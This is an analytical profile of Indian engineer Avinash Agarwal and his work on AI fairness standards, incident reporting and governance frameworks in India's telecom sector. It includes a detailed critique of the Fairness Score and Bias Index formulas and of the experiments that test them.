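# Avinash Agarwal and his work on AI standards in India's Department of Telecommunications

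## Career, doctoral research and publications

Avinash Agarwal is an Indian government engineer who works on technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). He belongs to the Indian Telecom Service, the central government's cadre of telecom engineers, and spent several years at the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), which writes India's telecom standards. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022) proposed the Fairness Score, a single number for how evenly an AI system treats different groups of people. In 2023, TEC included the score in a national standard, "Fairness Assessment and Rating of Artificial Intelligence Systems" (TEC 57050:2023). Since 2024 Agarwal has also written about how telecom operators should report failures of their AI systems.

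Agarwal and his most frequent co-author, Manisha J. Nene of the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology in Pune, note in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2026) that India has no AI law that applies across all sectors. A standard or reporting rule for one sector can therefore matter more there than it would in the European Union. India's telecom network is the world's second largest by subscribers, with over 1.19 billion in September 2024, according to *AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (2025), a legal study of several jurisdictions. Telecom networks already use AI to help manage traffic and allocate radio spectrum.

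### The institutions

The Department of Telecommunications (DoT), part of the Ministry of Communications, makes telecom policy and rules. TEC, its technical arm, usually works on equipment. It writes specifications and test procedures and publishes the procedure for the mandatory testing and certification of telecom hardware.

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), a separate body, regulates the operators and advises the government. In July 2023 it issued recommendations on AI and big data in telecom. In December 2026 its chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, said that cybercrime and financial fraud were outside its remit, as Mohan reported in *'Addressing cybercrime, financial fraud beyond TRAI's scope'* (2026).

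The Indian Telecom Service supplies engineers and managers to the DoT and related public bodies, and an officer's successive posts can cover very different subjects. The TEC fairness standard is an official document, but an officer's research papers are not government policy, and Agarwal and Nene state in their 2026 article that the views in it are personal.

### Posts in telecom, broadcasting and standards

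The fullest accounts of Agarwal's career are biographies published in 2023 and 2024 by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. According to the 2024 speaker profile, he earned a Bachelor of Engineering in electronics and communication from MNIT Jaipur in 1992 and an M.Tech. in computer science and technology from the Indian Institute of Technology, Roorkee, in 1994. He belongs to the 1992 batch, or annual intake, of the Indian Telecom Service, and by 2024 had over 30 years' experience in telecommunications, information technology and broadcasting.

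The ITU's *Biographies* of May 2023 describe two of his earlier posts, without dates. At Bharat Broadband Network Limited, a public company, he was state head for Haryana in the BharatNet project, which was to bring optical fibre to more than 6,000 gram panchayats (village councils) there. At Prasar Bharati, the public broadcaster, he was Additional Director General for IT and led digital projects for its television and radio networks, Doordarshan and All India Radio. These included the NewsOnAir mobile app, part of a project that put more than 230 radio channels online along with live television, podcasts and text news in several languages.

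By May 2023 he was Deputy Director General for Convergence and Broadcasting at TEC, where his role included drawing up standards, guidelines and test procedures for "telecom equipment and emerging technologies", which may include AI. The ITU lists the ethics of AI as one of his research interests but does not otherwise mention AI among his official duties.

Most of his committee work at the time was also on other subjects. India maintains National Working Groups that match the ITU's study groups and settle the Indian position before international meetings. Agarwal chaired the one on broadband cable and television and was vice-chair of the one on economic and policy issues in international telecommunication. He also chaired a working group on data anonymisation, the post closest to his research, with support from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). By 2024 he was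 vice-chair of Study Group 5 in the ITU's radiocommunication sector and rapporteur (the expert who leads work on one assigned question) for Question 11 of Study Group 9, the cable and television group in its standardisation sector.

Agarwal moved from TEC to the DoT's headquarters at Sanchar Bhawan in New Delhi at some point before September 2025, judging by the affiliations on his papers. He listed TEC as his employer in January 2022 and again in April 2025, when he, Kumar and Nene posted *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) online. He listed the DoT in September 2025 on *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Nene. The date of the move is only approximate because an online copy can carry an old affiliation.

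Agarwal's present post is unclear. *Nishpaksh*, by Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, still listed the DoT as his affiliation in January 2026, as did his journal article with Nene, published in April 2026. Neither gives his job title. The department's *Who's Who* omits him, but the list is out of date. It names Ashwini Vaishnaw as minister, and he left that office in 2024, when Agarwal was still at TEC.

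### Doctoral research

In 2024 Agarwal was studying for a Ph.D. in trustworthy AI at the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, under the Ministry of Defence. "Trustworthy AI" covers properties such as fairness, robustness and transparency. The ITU's biography of May 2023 lists his two engineering degrees but no doctoral study, which suggests that he enrolled later, though a short biography may have omitted it. The ITU does not name his supervisor. It may be Nene, who works at the institute and had begun publishing with Agarwal by 2024, but no public source confirms this. It is also unclear whether he has finished the degree.

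The joint papers are the best public guide to what the research contains, and the five-layer paper is the one that ties it together. Agarwal and Nene begin from a gap in AI regulation. A law such as the European Union's AI Act can demand that a high-risk system undergo a fairness assessment and still leave open the method, the benchmark and the tool. Their answer is to lay out governance as a descending series:

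1. Governments and multilateral organisations make laws, regulations and policies.
2. Standards organisations turn each broad principle into specific requirements.
3. The same organisations set out a test procedure for each requirement.
4. Universities, researchers and industry supply the tools and metrics for running the tests.
5. Developers and auditors certify that a system has passed.

An analyst using the framework picks one topic, looks for what already exists at each layer, and treats an empty layer as work to be done. Agarwal and Nene apply it to fairness and incident reporting, which they chose for contrast. Fairness has plenty of principles, standards and software but little certification. Incident reporting has gaps at every layer: few legal duties to report, no agreed definition of an AI incident, no common way to grade severity, little automation and no certification.

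Agarwal and Nene call these two case studies a validation of the framework, which is too strong. The studies show that two people who know the field can sort existing laws and tools into five layers, but the paper has no evidence on whether a regulator who used the framework would govern AI any better. The sorting is also not entirely clear-cut, since the TEC fairness standard fills both the second and third layers for India. Much of the Indian column comes from work close to Agarwal and Nene. Besides the standard, it includes the Fairness Score, the related Bias Index (a measure for one characteristic, such as gender) and Nishpaksh, a software tool for applying the standard, on which Agarwal later co-wrote a paper.

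Agarwal and Nene argue more persuasively against a single AI regulator. They say a principle such as fairness can be the same everywhere, but hospital systems and telecom networks need different tests, so the bodies that know each sector should handle the lower layers. Their plan is weak on coordination, because they want collaboration and shared infrastructure across the layers but don't say who would organise it. In their 2026 article, they take the same sectoral approach to AI incidents and propose building incident reporting into India's existing telecom rules.

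### Co-authors and publications

Agarwal's first co-authors on fairness were Harsh Agarwal, then at the software company Adobe, and Nihaarika Agarwal, then at the Manipal Institute of Technology. Harsh Agarwal also co-wrote a seven-layer model, published in 2024, with checklists for assessing fairness at each stage of an AI system's life. Mayashankar Kumar, a colleague at TEC, joined Agarwal and Nene for the 2025 paper on widening the TEC fairness standard. Shashank Prakash and Ranjitha Prasad, who wrote the Nishpaksh paper with Agarwal, are at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi (IIIT Delhi). IndiaAI, a MeitY initiative, funded their work.

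That last collaboration had a formal link behind it. The news item *MeitY and DoT working on projects for fair AI development* reported that the two government bodies had signed memoranda of understanding with IIIT Delhi and Amrita University, among others.

Nene is Agarwal's only co-author on incident reporting. They presented three conference papers in 2024. One set out a formal reporting process for critical infrastructure, and another made recommendations for standardising reports. In the third, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), they drew up a common set of fields for recording incidents. They posted that paper online in January 2025.

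| Date | Co-authors | Venue | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022; journal issue 2023 | Harsh Agarwal, Nihaarika Agarwal | *AI and Ethics* | Fairness Score and a certification procedure |
| 2024 | Harsh Agarwal | *AI and Ethics* | Seven-layer model for fairness assessment |
| 2024 | Nene | IEEE CONECCT conference | Process for reporting AI incidents |
| 2024 | Nene | ITU Kaleidoscope conference | Recommendations for standardising incident reports |
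| 2024; online January 2025 | Nene | IEEE PuneCon conference | Schema and taxonomy for incident databases |
| 2025 | Kumar, Nene | COMSNETS conference | Extension of the TEC fairness standard to images, text and generative AI |
| 2025 | Nene | *Transforming Government: People, Process and Policy* | Five-layer framework for AI governance |
| January 2026 | Prakash, Prasad | Preprint | Nishpaksh, a tool for applying the standard |
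| April 2026 | Nene | *Computer Law & Security Review* | Incident reporting in Indian telecom law |

Avinash Agarwal is a common name, so searching for it also returns other people's work. Two of the papers discussed here share an ORCID, a permanent identifier for researchers, and five share a government e-mail address. The other two conference papers and the seven-layer model are listed under his name, with the same co-authors, in the bibliographies of his later work. Some bibliographies reverse the authors' names and list the Kaleidoscope paper under "Avinash and Manisha", which makes it easy to miss.

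Nene is a co-author of six of the nine papers. Agarwal is the first author of all nine except the Nishpaksh paper, where he is listed last. Most of the papers recommend a procedure, a framework or a rule, and only the Fairness Score and Nishpaksh papers report experiments on data. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a study from August 2026, lists the most recent paper, the April 2026 article, among its scholarly sources. This is a modest sign of influence and does not show whether any official has acted on the proposals.

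### Who drafted the TEC fairness standard

TEC issued the standard, and Agarwal's papers cite it under TEC's name without identifying the people who wrote it. Agarwal and his colleagues credit TEC with developing the standard and trace its two combined measures, the Bias Index and the Fairness Score, to the 2022 paper.

Some evidence suggests that Agarwal helped draft the standard. He worked at TEC before and after it came out, framing standards was part of his job, and the document uses measures he had proposed about a year earlier. But his division in May 2023 was Convergence and Broadcasting, and neither ITU biography mentions the standard. Someone else at TEC could have picked up his published idea, or a committee could have written the standard with his advice. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that TEC adopted measures Agarwal and his co-authors had invented.

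Agarwal writes about the standard as an insider. When the 2025 paper on widening the standard appeared, two of its three authors listed TEC as their employer, and the first had helped devise the measures at its centre. They call the standard's approach "a significant advancement". Their closeness to the standard makes their account of how it works valuable, but a reader would want someone outside TEC to judge its quality.

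## The national standard for assessing fairness in AI systems

Two industry associations responded to TEC's consultations in 2022 and 2023, and their responses contain the most useful outside criticism of the fairness standard, though only in its draft form. Most other accounts come from official announcements or from Agarwal and his co-authors. These sources are good evidence of what the standard contains and what companies disliked about it, but none of them reports a test of whether the method works.

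### Consultation and publication

On 22 February 2022, about a month after the Fairness Score paper appeared online, TEC invited suggestions on a plan for assessing the fairness of AI systems. In the announcement, which appears in Indian Bureaucracy's *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ Machine Learning Systems*, TEC called the plan a "Voluntary Fairness Assessment" and said it aimed to build public trust. The consultation was due to close on 8 March, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. TEC asked, among other things, which measures of fairness companies already used.

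NASSCOM (2022), the trade association of India's technology companies, argued in March that the concept of fairness was not yet clear enough for a standard, even a voluntary one. It called fairness a value judgement and said that no single definition suits every system. Fairness can mean giving everyone the same resources or giving people what they need, for example, and a measure of the first can't detect the second. NASSCOM added that ideas of fairness vary between cultures and that no Indian government body had adopted an official definition.

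TEC still issued a draft on 29 December 2022. NASSCOM had softened its position by February, when it called the draft a good approach because companies needed uniform measures, and made nine recommendations (NASSCOM, 2023). Several were to make the text plainer, with a glossary and worked examples from particular sectors. Others were to test the draft in telecom together with TRAI, and on government systems such as DigiYatra, which admits air passengers by facial recognition, or the software behind "faceless" income tax assessment. NASSCOM also suggested a label showing users a system's fairness score. It repeated its concern from 2022 that the draft might not work everywhere because bias differs from sector to sector.

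BSA, a lobby group for the global software industry whose members include Microsoft and IBM, objected to more of the draft's substance. In *The Telecom Engineering Centre's Draft Standard on Fairness Assessment and Rating* (2023), it asked TEC to limit the standard to high-risk systems and to drop its support for third-party audits. BSA pointed out that no professional body trained or supervised AI auditors, so the quality of audits would vary and companies would have to hand sensitive data to firms that nobody oversaw. It also saw a contradiction in TEC accepting that the right measure of fairness depends on the context while still prescribing how to score and test for it.

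TEC published the final standard, a 55-page document, on 7 July 2023, as OpenGov Asia reported. It is unclear how many of NASSCOM's nine recommendations TEC adopted. Public descriptions of the final version mention no label and no trial with TRAI or on a government system. BSA seems to have lost on its main points. According to OpenGov Asia's *India Advancing Responsible AI*, organisations can use the standard for self-assessment or for an independent audit, and TEC kept the combined score. BSA may have had more success with a smaller complaint, that TEC mentioned the AI lifecycle without naming its stages. Agarwal and colleagues' summary of the final standard lists data collection, training, validation and deployment.

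Agarwal's division at TEC, Convergence and Broadcasting, appears to have run the consultation. BSA addressed its response to him as the division's head, and the reference number on TEC's first call for input contains the initials "C&B". His division's role makes it more likely that he helped draft the standard, but it doesn't show who wrote the text.

### How an assessment works

An example shows the three steps of an assessment. Suppose a telecom operator trains a model on past traffic records to predict which cells (areas covered by a single antenna) will be congested each evening. The operator gives extra capacity to the cells the model flags and wants to know whether rural areas lose out.

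In the first step, the operator's staff fill in a questionnaire about the system's components, data and model type, which determines whether its risk of bias is rated high, medium or low. According to BSA, high-risk systems in the draft included those that could seriously affect people's safety or their eligibility for certain benefits. The capacity model is hard to rate because a congested cell can cause a small harm, such as a slow video call, but can also delay an emergency call. The rating helps determine how much test data the operator needs, how varied the data must be and how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

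The standard distinguishes three origins of bias, and the capacity model could have all three. If the operator has always built more in cities, its records will have a pre-existing bias, showing heavy urban use partly because rural customers had less capacity to use. A technical bias comes from the model's design or training, for instance if the developers tune it only for total traffic carried. An emergent bias appears later, when the operator uses the model in a region unlike the one in its training data.

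In the second step, the operator picks measures of fairness and sets a threshold for each. Agarwal and colleagues give two examples. Statistical parity difference compares how often each group gets the favourable result. Equal opportunity difference makes the same comparison, but only among the cases that should have received it.

Statistical parity difference and equal opportunity difference can lead to opposite verdicts on the same model. Suppose 50 of 100 urban cells and 20 of 100 rural cells will be congested tonight. The model flags 45 of the urban cells and 18 of the rural cells, with no false alarms, and the operator adds capacity to the cells it flags. Extra capacity goes to 45% of urban cells and 18% of rural cells, a statistical parity difference of 27 percentage points. But the model has found 90% of the congested cells in both groups, so the equal opportunity difference is zero.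 With a threshold of 10 points for each measure, the operator fails only on statistical parity.

This example illustrates NASSCOM's 2022 objection with numbers. Both calculations are correct, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters for mobile coverage. BSA wanted developers to have more freedom in that decision. The example gives a reason for caution, because an operator that can choose its measure after seeing the results can choose one that it passes. Requiring the operator to justify its choice before testing would help.

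The third step, testing, combines a review of how the developers built the system, calculation of the chosen measures, and scenarios that imitate real use. For the capacity model, a scenario might be a festival that fills a rural district with visitors, or a flood that knocks out neighbouring cells. The operator tests the system before and after deployment and records the results in a template report. The operator can also combine the measures into a Bias Index for each protected attribute and a Fairness Score for the whole system.

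Protected attributes are also hard to apply to the telecom example, because its capacity model makes decisions about places, while the attributes Agarwal and colleagues give as examples (race, gender and age) belong to people. The operator would have to treat geography as a protected attribute or find out who lives in each cell. Agarwal and colleagues do warn that AI in future 6G networks could allocate resources unfairly by geography or device type, but they don't work through an example.

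### A voluntary standard for data in tables

TEC planned the assessment as voluntary from the start, and BSA read the draft the same way. But BSA noticed that the draft allowed for the possibility that regulators in some sectors might require a certificate from an outside auditor, which could make the standard compulsory there without any change to its text. That had not happened by 2025, when Agarwal and Nene described certification under the standard as still under discussion.

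The standard concentrates on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns, and on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Its coverage is therefore narrower than its title suggests. A model that scores loan applications fits both conditions, but a customer-service chatbot or facial recognition system does not. DigiYatra, one of the systems on which NASSCOM wanted a trial, would thus be largely outside the standard's scope. According to IIIT-Delhi, the Nishpaksh software has the same limits.

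Agarwal, Kumar and Nene proposed in 2025 to extend the standard to images, text and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They took their tests from existing research:

- For images, one option is to turn visible features into a table, which an assessor can then check for missing or rare groups. Another is to try a model on a dataset other than the one it learned from, since a sharp drop in accuracy can reveal a bias in the original images.
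- For text, the Word Embedding Association Test uses the fact that language software represents words as points in a mathematical space. The assessor measures whether "engineer" lies closer to "he" and "nurse" closer to "she". A related test does the same for whole sentences.
- Gender-swapped test sets check behaviour more directly. The assessor replaces "he" with "she" throughout a set of sentences, runs the model on both versions and compares its performance.
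- For large language models, an assessor can compare how probable the model finds two sentences that differ only in the group they mention, or check whether its writing describes some groups more negatively than others.

Agarwal and colleagues report no trial of any of these tests on any AI system, Indian or otherwise. They also leave out much of what a standard would need, including thresholds for the new tests and an explanation of how the results would feed into the Bias Index. Some of the tests require access to a model's internal representations or probabilities, which companies often don't give to outsiders. A model could also do well on word associations and still write biased letters of recommendation, so an assessor would need to know how strongly word-association scores correlate with bias in the model's writing.

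The proposal is also less specific to India than one might expect from a national standards body. Agarwal and colleagues list race, gender, age, nationality, occupation and religion among the kinds of discrimination that language models can show, but not caste. The gender-swapping test suits English better than Hindi, which uses the same pronouns for men and women and often marks gender on the verb, so a tester would have to rewrite the sentences instead of swapping one word. In 2022, NASSCOM had asked for an idea of fairness based on Indian conditions, which the extension does not yet provide.

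TEC does not appear to have revised the standard since. It is working on language models in a separate project, TRACK-LLM, with Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a private university. In February 2024, Agarwal signed the agreement that began TEC's collaboration with the university. The project was still under development in August 2026, according to the university's *TRACK-LLM*. The framework is meant to cover traceability, transparency, risk, context and the reliability of a model's knowledge, but the list does not include fairness, so TRACK-LLM may not do what Agarwal, Kumar and Nene had in mind.

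### The robustness standard

TEC also planned a second standard, on robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working despite errors, unusual inputs or deliberate attacks. Niraj Verma, a senior DoT official, said at a meeting in Geneva in May 2024 that TEC was already working on it, according to India Education Diary's *India participates in ITU's WSIS+20 Forum High-Level Event and 'AI for Good'*. *MeitY and DoT working on projects for fair AI development* reported that TEC then consulted on a voluntary standard for AI in telecom networks and digital infrastructure, with comments due by 15 December 2024.

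Agarwal and Nene wrote in 2025 that TEC was still developing a robustness standard modelled on the fairness standard. It is unclear whether TEC has issued it since. Robustness may be easier to standardise than fairness, because people disagree less about whether a network should survive a bad input than about what counts as a fair share of capacity.

### What the five-layer framework found

Agarwal and Nene's five-layer framework places the fairness standard in a larger scheme. The table shows what they found at each layer as of 2025. ISO, IEC and IEEE are international standards bodies, and AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn are free software from IBM and Microsoft, respectively.

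| Layer | Fairness worldwide | Fairness in India | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and policy | EU AI Act; OECD principles | National AI strategy, but no AI law | Few duties to report |
| Standards | ISO/IEC report on bias | TEC fairness standard | No agreed definition or record format |
| Assessment procedures | IEEE and ITU drafts | TEC fairness standard | No common way to judge severity or causes |
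| Tools and measures | AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and others | Nishpaksh, then in development; Fairness Score and Bias Index | Manual entry of reports |
| Certification | A few schemes, including one from IEEE | Early discussions | None |

The ITU draft on the quality of conversational AI lists the Fairness Score and the Bias Index among its measures. If the ITU adopts the draft in that form, Agarwal's measures will be part of an international recommendation as well as an Indian standard.

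The bottom row for fairness has little in it, which supports BSA's complaint that there were hardly any qualified auditors. Agarwal and Nene describe a proposal for universities to set up assessment labs, on the grounds that they have fewer commercial conflicts of interest than private firms. That is reasonable, but TEC has also recruited universities to build the tools, and a university that audits with its own software has a reason not to find fault with the software. Agarwal and Nene also admit that small companies may lack the money and skills for detailed assessments, and suggest subsidies and training.

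India has since begun to close some of the gaps in incident reporting. In December 2025, TEC released a standard for recording AI incidents (Bansal, *India's Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents*, 2025). TRAI has also drafted a rule that would require operators to report serious incidents, according to Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026).

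The five-layer framework divides work among institutions, whereas Agarwal's earlier seven-layer model covers only a single AI system. In their 2025 review of earlier work, Agarwal and Nene fairly criticize existing frameworks, including the seven-layer model, for often giving too little detail on tools and procedures.

The two case studies are also circular as a validation of the five-layer framework. Agarwal and Nene applied it themselves to one field they already considered mature and one they did not, and found many filled layers in the first and few in the second. One of their 2024 papers had already described missing definitions and reporting formats for incidents, so the result could hardly have come out differently. TEC's 2025 incident standard does not validate the framework either, since Agarwal had worked at TEC and had been calling for such standards before the framework appeared.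 A better trial would give a topic on which neither of them had worked to two groups of analysts, only one of which had the framework, and compare the gaps each group found.

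## Experiments with the Fairness Score

Agarwal's governance proposals are difficult to test, but readers can recalculate much of the Fairness Score because it is mostly arithmetic. Agarwal and colleagues published the formulas in 2022 with results for public datasets, and Prakash and colleagues added a smaller experiment with the Nishpaksh software in 2026. The score responds to large gaps between groups, but one of its five measures, disparate impact, usually determines the result. The two papers also calculate the score differently.

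### Five measures and two formulas

Each measure compares an unprivileged group, such as women, with a privileged one, such as men. The 2022 method uses five, including the two from the example of the telecom operator:

- Statistical parity difference is the gap in the share of each group with the favourable outcome, unprivileged minus privileged. The ideal value is 0.
- Disparate impact compares the same two shares by division, with the unprivileged group on top. The ideal value is 1.
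- Equal opportunity difference is the gap in true positive rates, meaning the proportion of each group's deserving cases that the model gets right. The ideal value is 0.
- Equal mis-opportunity difference is the gap in false positive rates, meaning how often the model gives the favourable outcome to people who should not have it. The ideal value is 0.
- Average odds difference is the average of the equal opportunity and equal mis-opportunity differences. The ideal value is again 0.

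Agarwal and colleagues calculate statistical parity and disparate impact from the labels in the training data rather than from the model's predictions, so only the other three measures describe the model's behavior.

The Bias Index combines the measures for one protected attribute:

$$BI_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(M_{ij}-M'_j\right)^2}$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is the value of measure $j$ for attribute $i$, $M'_j$ is the ideal value of that measure, and $n$ is the number of measures. The assessor squares the difference between each measure and its ideal value, averages the squares and takes the square root. Squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling out and gives large differences much more weight than small ones.

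The Fairness Score does the same with the Bias Indexes of all $m$ protected attributes and subtracts the result from 1:

$$FS = 1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}BI_i^2}$$

A system passes with a score of at least 0.9. For a single attribute, a Bias Index of up to 0.1 counts as unbiased.

### The 2022 experiments

The experiments were a trial run for a twelve-step certification procedure, in which an outside auditor would test a system and certify it if it passed. Agarwal and colleagues made seven versions from three public datasets, some more biased than others. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on 85% of the records in each version and tested it on the other 15%. If the method worked, the score would be low for biased data and high for balanced data.

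Their clearest example is UCI Adult, a set of American census records that researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The original data gave Bias Indexes of 0.1864 for race, 0.3114 for gender and 0.4948 for marital status. The squares of these numbers average 0.1255. Subtracting the square root of that average, 0.3543, from 1 gives a Fairness Score of 0.6457, a clear fail. Marital status accounts for about 65% of the sum of the squares.

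Agarwal and colleagues then balanced the data for marital status, and the score rose sharply to 0.8909, just short of a pass. The race and gender indexes must have dropped as well, because if they had stayed the same, even a marital status index of zero would have produced a score of only 0.79. They probably dropped because the attributes overlap, as they would if most of the married people in the records were men.

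The rise is limited evidence for the method. Balancing a dataset normally means adding or removing records until the favourable outcome is equally common in each group. This necessarily moves statistical parity to 0 and disparate impact to 1, because the method calculates both from the training labels. The experiment is therefore a useful check that the formula responds to changes in its inputs, but it provides little evidence of whether the score would detect a biased model in use.

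Agarwal and colleagues found no significant bias in the health insurance data, yet the score was 0.8878, below their own pass mark. They argue that thresholds should depend on context in such cases, so an auditor could accept 0.88 for one use and require 0.95 for another. That is sensible if the auditor chooses the threshold, like the measures, before the test.

### How disparate impact dominates

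The gender result for UCI Adult shows how the five measures contribute. *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naïve Bayes* (Junior, Yussif and colleagues, 2026) reprints four of the five values, and the fifth, the average odds difference, follows from its definition. Together, the five values reproduce the published index of 0.3114. The shares in the last column and the other recalculated figures below do not appear in either paper.

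| Measure | Distance from ideal | Share of squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 0.1945 | 8% |
| Disparate impact | 0.6402 | 85% |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.1257 | 3% |
| Equal mis-opportunity difference | 0.0958 | 2% |
| Average odds difference | 0.1108 | 3% |

In these records, about 11% of women and 30% of men earn more than $50,000. The difference between these shares is 19 percentage points, and their ratio is 0.36, which is 0.64 from its ideal of 1. Although both measures compare the same two shares, the ratio contributes eleven times as much to the index as the difference does. The imbalance is even greater for race, where disparate impact, at roughly 0.6, accounts for about 93% of the squared distance.

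Agarwal and colleagues combine several measures because, they argue, no single measure captures fairness. The principle is right, but their formula loses most of the benefit of combining them. The measures also overlap, because statistical parity and disparate impact are calculated from the same pair of shares, and average odds adds no information beyond the two error gaps.

A second consequence is that correcting a model's error rates may barely lower its Bias Index. If a developer adjusts the Adult model until its error rates are identical for men and women, the three measures of the model's behaviour drop to zero. But the training labels have not changed, so the Bias Index for gender only falls from 0.311 to 0.299, and the model still fails by a wide margin.

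A developer who keeps the training data private, as the certification procedure allows, scores much better because the auditor then has to leave out statistical parity and disparate impact. For the same model, the Bias Index for race drops from 0.186 to about 0.03, which passes, and the index for gender drops from 0.311 to 0.111, which narrowly fails. An auditor could fix this by publishing separate results for the data and the model, and by not comparing a score based on five measures with one based on three.

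A system can also pass because the score averages across attributes. A system with a gender Bias Index of 0.17 fails if gender is the only attribute assessed. If the developer adds two attributes with indexes of zero, the Fairness Score becomes 0.902 and the system passes, although its gender bias has not changed. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the score lets people evaluate a system's fairness at a glance. Anyone relying on it should also check the separate Bias Indexes, which would show the problem in this example.

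Agarwal and colleagues also call for periodic recertification. That would help when a system's behaviour changes after its first test, but a second audit with the same formula would repeat the first one's errors.

### Nishpaksh and the COMPAS test

Nishpaksh turns the three steps of the TEC fairness standard into a web dashboard. A user first rates the risk of bias from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) in seven areas, including the data, the model, human oversight and the conditions of deployment. Once the user chooses measures and thresholds, the software calculates the results, estimates their uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, and compiles the report. It also checks for proxies, which are features that stand in for a protected attribute. Prakash and colleagues mention caste, region and economic background as particular concerns in India.

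They tested it on American data, however. Some American courts use a tool called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and the COMPAS dataset records who did so within two years. Prakash and colleagues trained three logistic regression models, which are simple models that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The baseline model had a constraint meant to enforce statistical parity. The other two had no constraint and used features related to race or to gender. The first five rows of the table show the published results, and 0 is ideal in each. "Normalised disparate impact" is disparate impact minus 1, and "equalised odds" is the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, ignoring their signs.

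| Measure | "Fair" baseline | "Racial bias" model | "Gender bias" model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 0.187 | 0.106 | -0.287 |
| Normalised disparate impact | 0.753 | 0.368 | -0.699 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.226 | 0.094 | -0.368 |
| Average odds difference | 0.176 | 0.074 | -0.273 |
| Equalised odds | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |
| *Recalculated Bias Index, from ideal values* | 0.378 | 0.182 | 0.414 |
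| *Recalculated Bias Index, from the baseline* | 0 | 0.196 | 0.761 |

Prakash and colleagues write that the baseline is closest to parity, but their table shows it further from parity than the "racial bias" model on every measure. Its gap of 18.7 percentage points is also poor for a model with a parity constraint. Someone may have swapped the first two column headings, which would make the text correct. The table also doesn't say whether each column compares races or sexes, so the columns may instead measure different things.

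The paper shows other signs of haste. Its equalised odds values are half what its own formula gives. They should be 0.352 for the baseline, 0.148 for the "racial bias" model and 0.546 for the "gender bias" model. The paper treats a prediction of 1 as favourable, but in its description of the data, 1 means the person reoffended. If the second column compares races and the third compares sexes, the formulas as printed imply that the models predicted reoffending for 39% of white defendants and 29% of others, and for 12% of men and 41% of women. Both patterns are the opposite of what researchers usually find in COMPAS, so the group labels or the outcome codes are probably reversed.

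The last two rows of the table concern a more serious problem. The 2022 paper's Bias Index measures distance from ideal values. Prakash and colleagues cite that paper for their Nishpaksh formula but measure distance from the baseline model. The baseline therefore gets a perfect index of 0 whatever its faults, and so does any model that has the same faults. On the printed values, the "racial bias" model has the lowest index of the three by the 2022 method but is worse than the baseline by the Nishpaksh formula.

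The papers also differ on disparate impact. Prakash and colleagues calculate it from the model's predictions, which is an improvement because an audit should measure the model. But they put the privileged group in the numerator, which matters because the index treats a ratio and its inverse differently. A disparate impact of 0.36 is 0.64 from the ideal, while its inverse, 2.78, is 1.78 away. Inverting the ratio in the UCI Adult example would raise the gender index from 0.311 to 0.805 without changing the data or the model. Taking the logarithm of the ratio would solve this, because a ratio and its inverse would then be equally far from parity.

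The abstract promises "standardized fairness scores", but the paper gives no Bias Index or Fairness Score for any of the three models. The table also omits the uncertainty ranges that the software can produce. The experiment shows that Nishpaksh can calculate and display group differences, but not that two auditors would reach the same score, which is the main thing a standard needs from its software.

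IIIT-Delhi has made the source code public, so outsiders can check which formulas the program uses. Few seem to have tried it so far. AIKosh, the Indian government's portal for AI tools and datasets, shows 1,100 views of the Nishpaksh page and four downloads. Some users may have gone straight to the code on GitHub, which the portal doesn't count.

### Use and criticism by others

Junior and colleagues, at the University of Cape Coast in Ghana, have made the most detailed outside use of the score. They modified naïve Bayes, a simple classification method, to reduce bias, partly by setting a separate decision threshold for each group. They report Fairness Scores of 0.909 on UCI Adult, 0.812 on COMPAS and 0.979 on the Framingham heart study, so two of the three pass.

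The Adult result should be a fail, because the score is 0.869 under the root mean square formula that Junior and colleagues print. Their figures instead match a plain average of the distances, which penalises large gaps less. They also use four measures and leave out average odds. Under the printed formula, COMPAS would still fail and Framingham would still pass.

Their Adult data also provide an unintended test of the score. The changes widened the gap between men's and women's true positive rates from 3.2 to 21.7 percentage points, and the gap in false positive rates from 0.8 to 14.8 points. Yet the reported score rose from 0.776 to 0.909, because disparate impact improved from 1.717 to exactly 1. The correct formula gives a similar rise, from 0.635 to 0.869. Nobody could tell from the score alone that the error gaps had widened, which might matter to a qualified woman whom the model overlooks,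 even if someone who cares most about equal rates of positive predictions would accept the result.

Junior and colleagues misunderstand the 2022 "fairness framework" when they conclude that their method beats it on gender bias. Agarwal and colleagues were measuring an ordinary model, not offering a way to repair one. Junior and colleagues also compare shares from one model's predictions with shares from the other's training labels, and they give the 2022 gender index as 0.2641 when the published figure is 0.3114.

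Broader research on fairness measures raises doubts about any combined score, though the two studies below do not examine Agarwal's. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) found that measures can conflict, as they did in the example of the telecom operator, and that the verdict can also change with the decision threshold or the definition of the groups. It recommends treating fairness as multidimensional and proposes an index of how much the measures disagree. Such an index would be useful alongside the Fairness Score because a Bias Index of 0.1 can mean five small gaps or one large one, and an auditor should respond differently to each.

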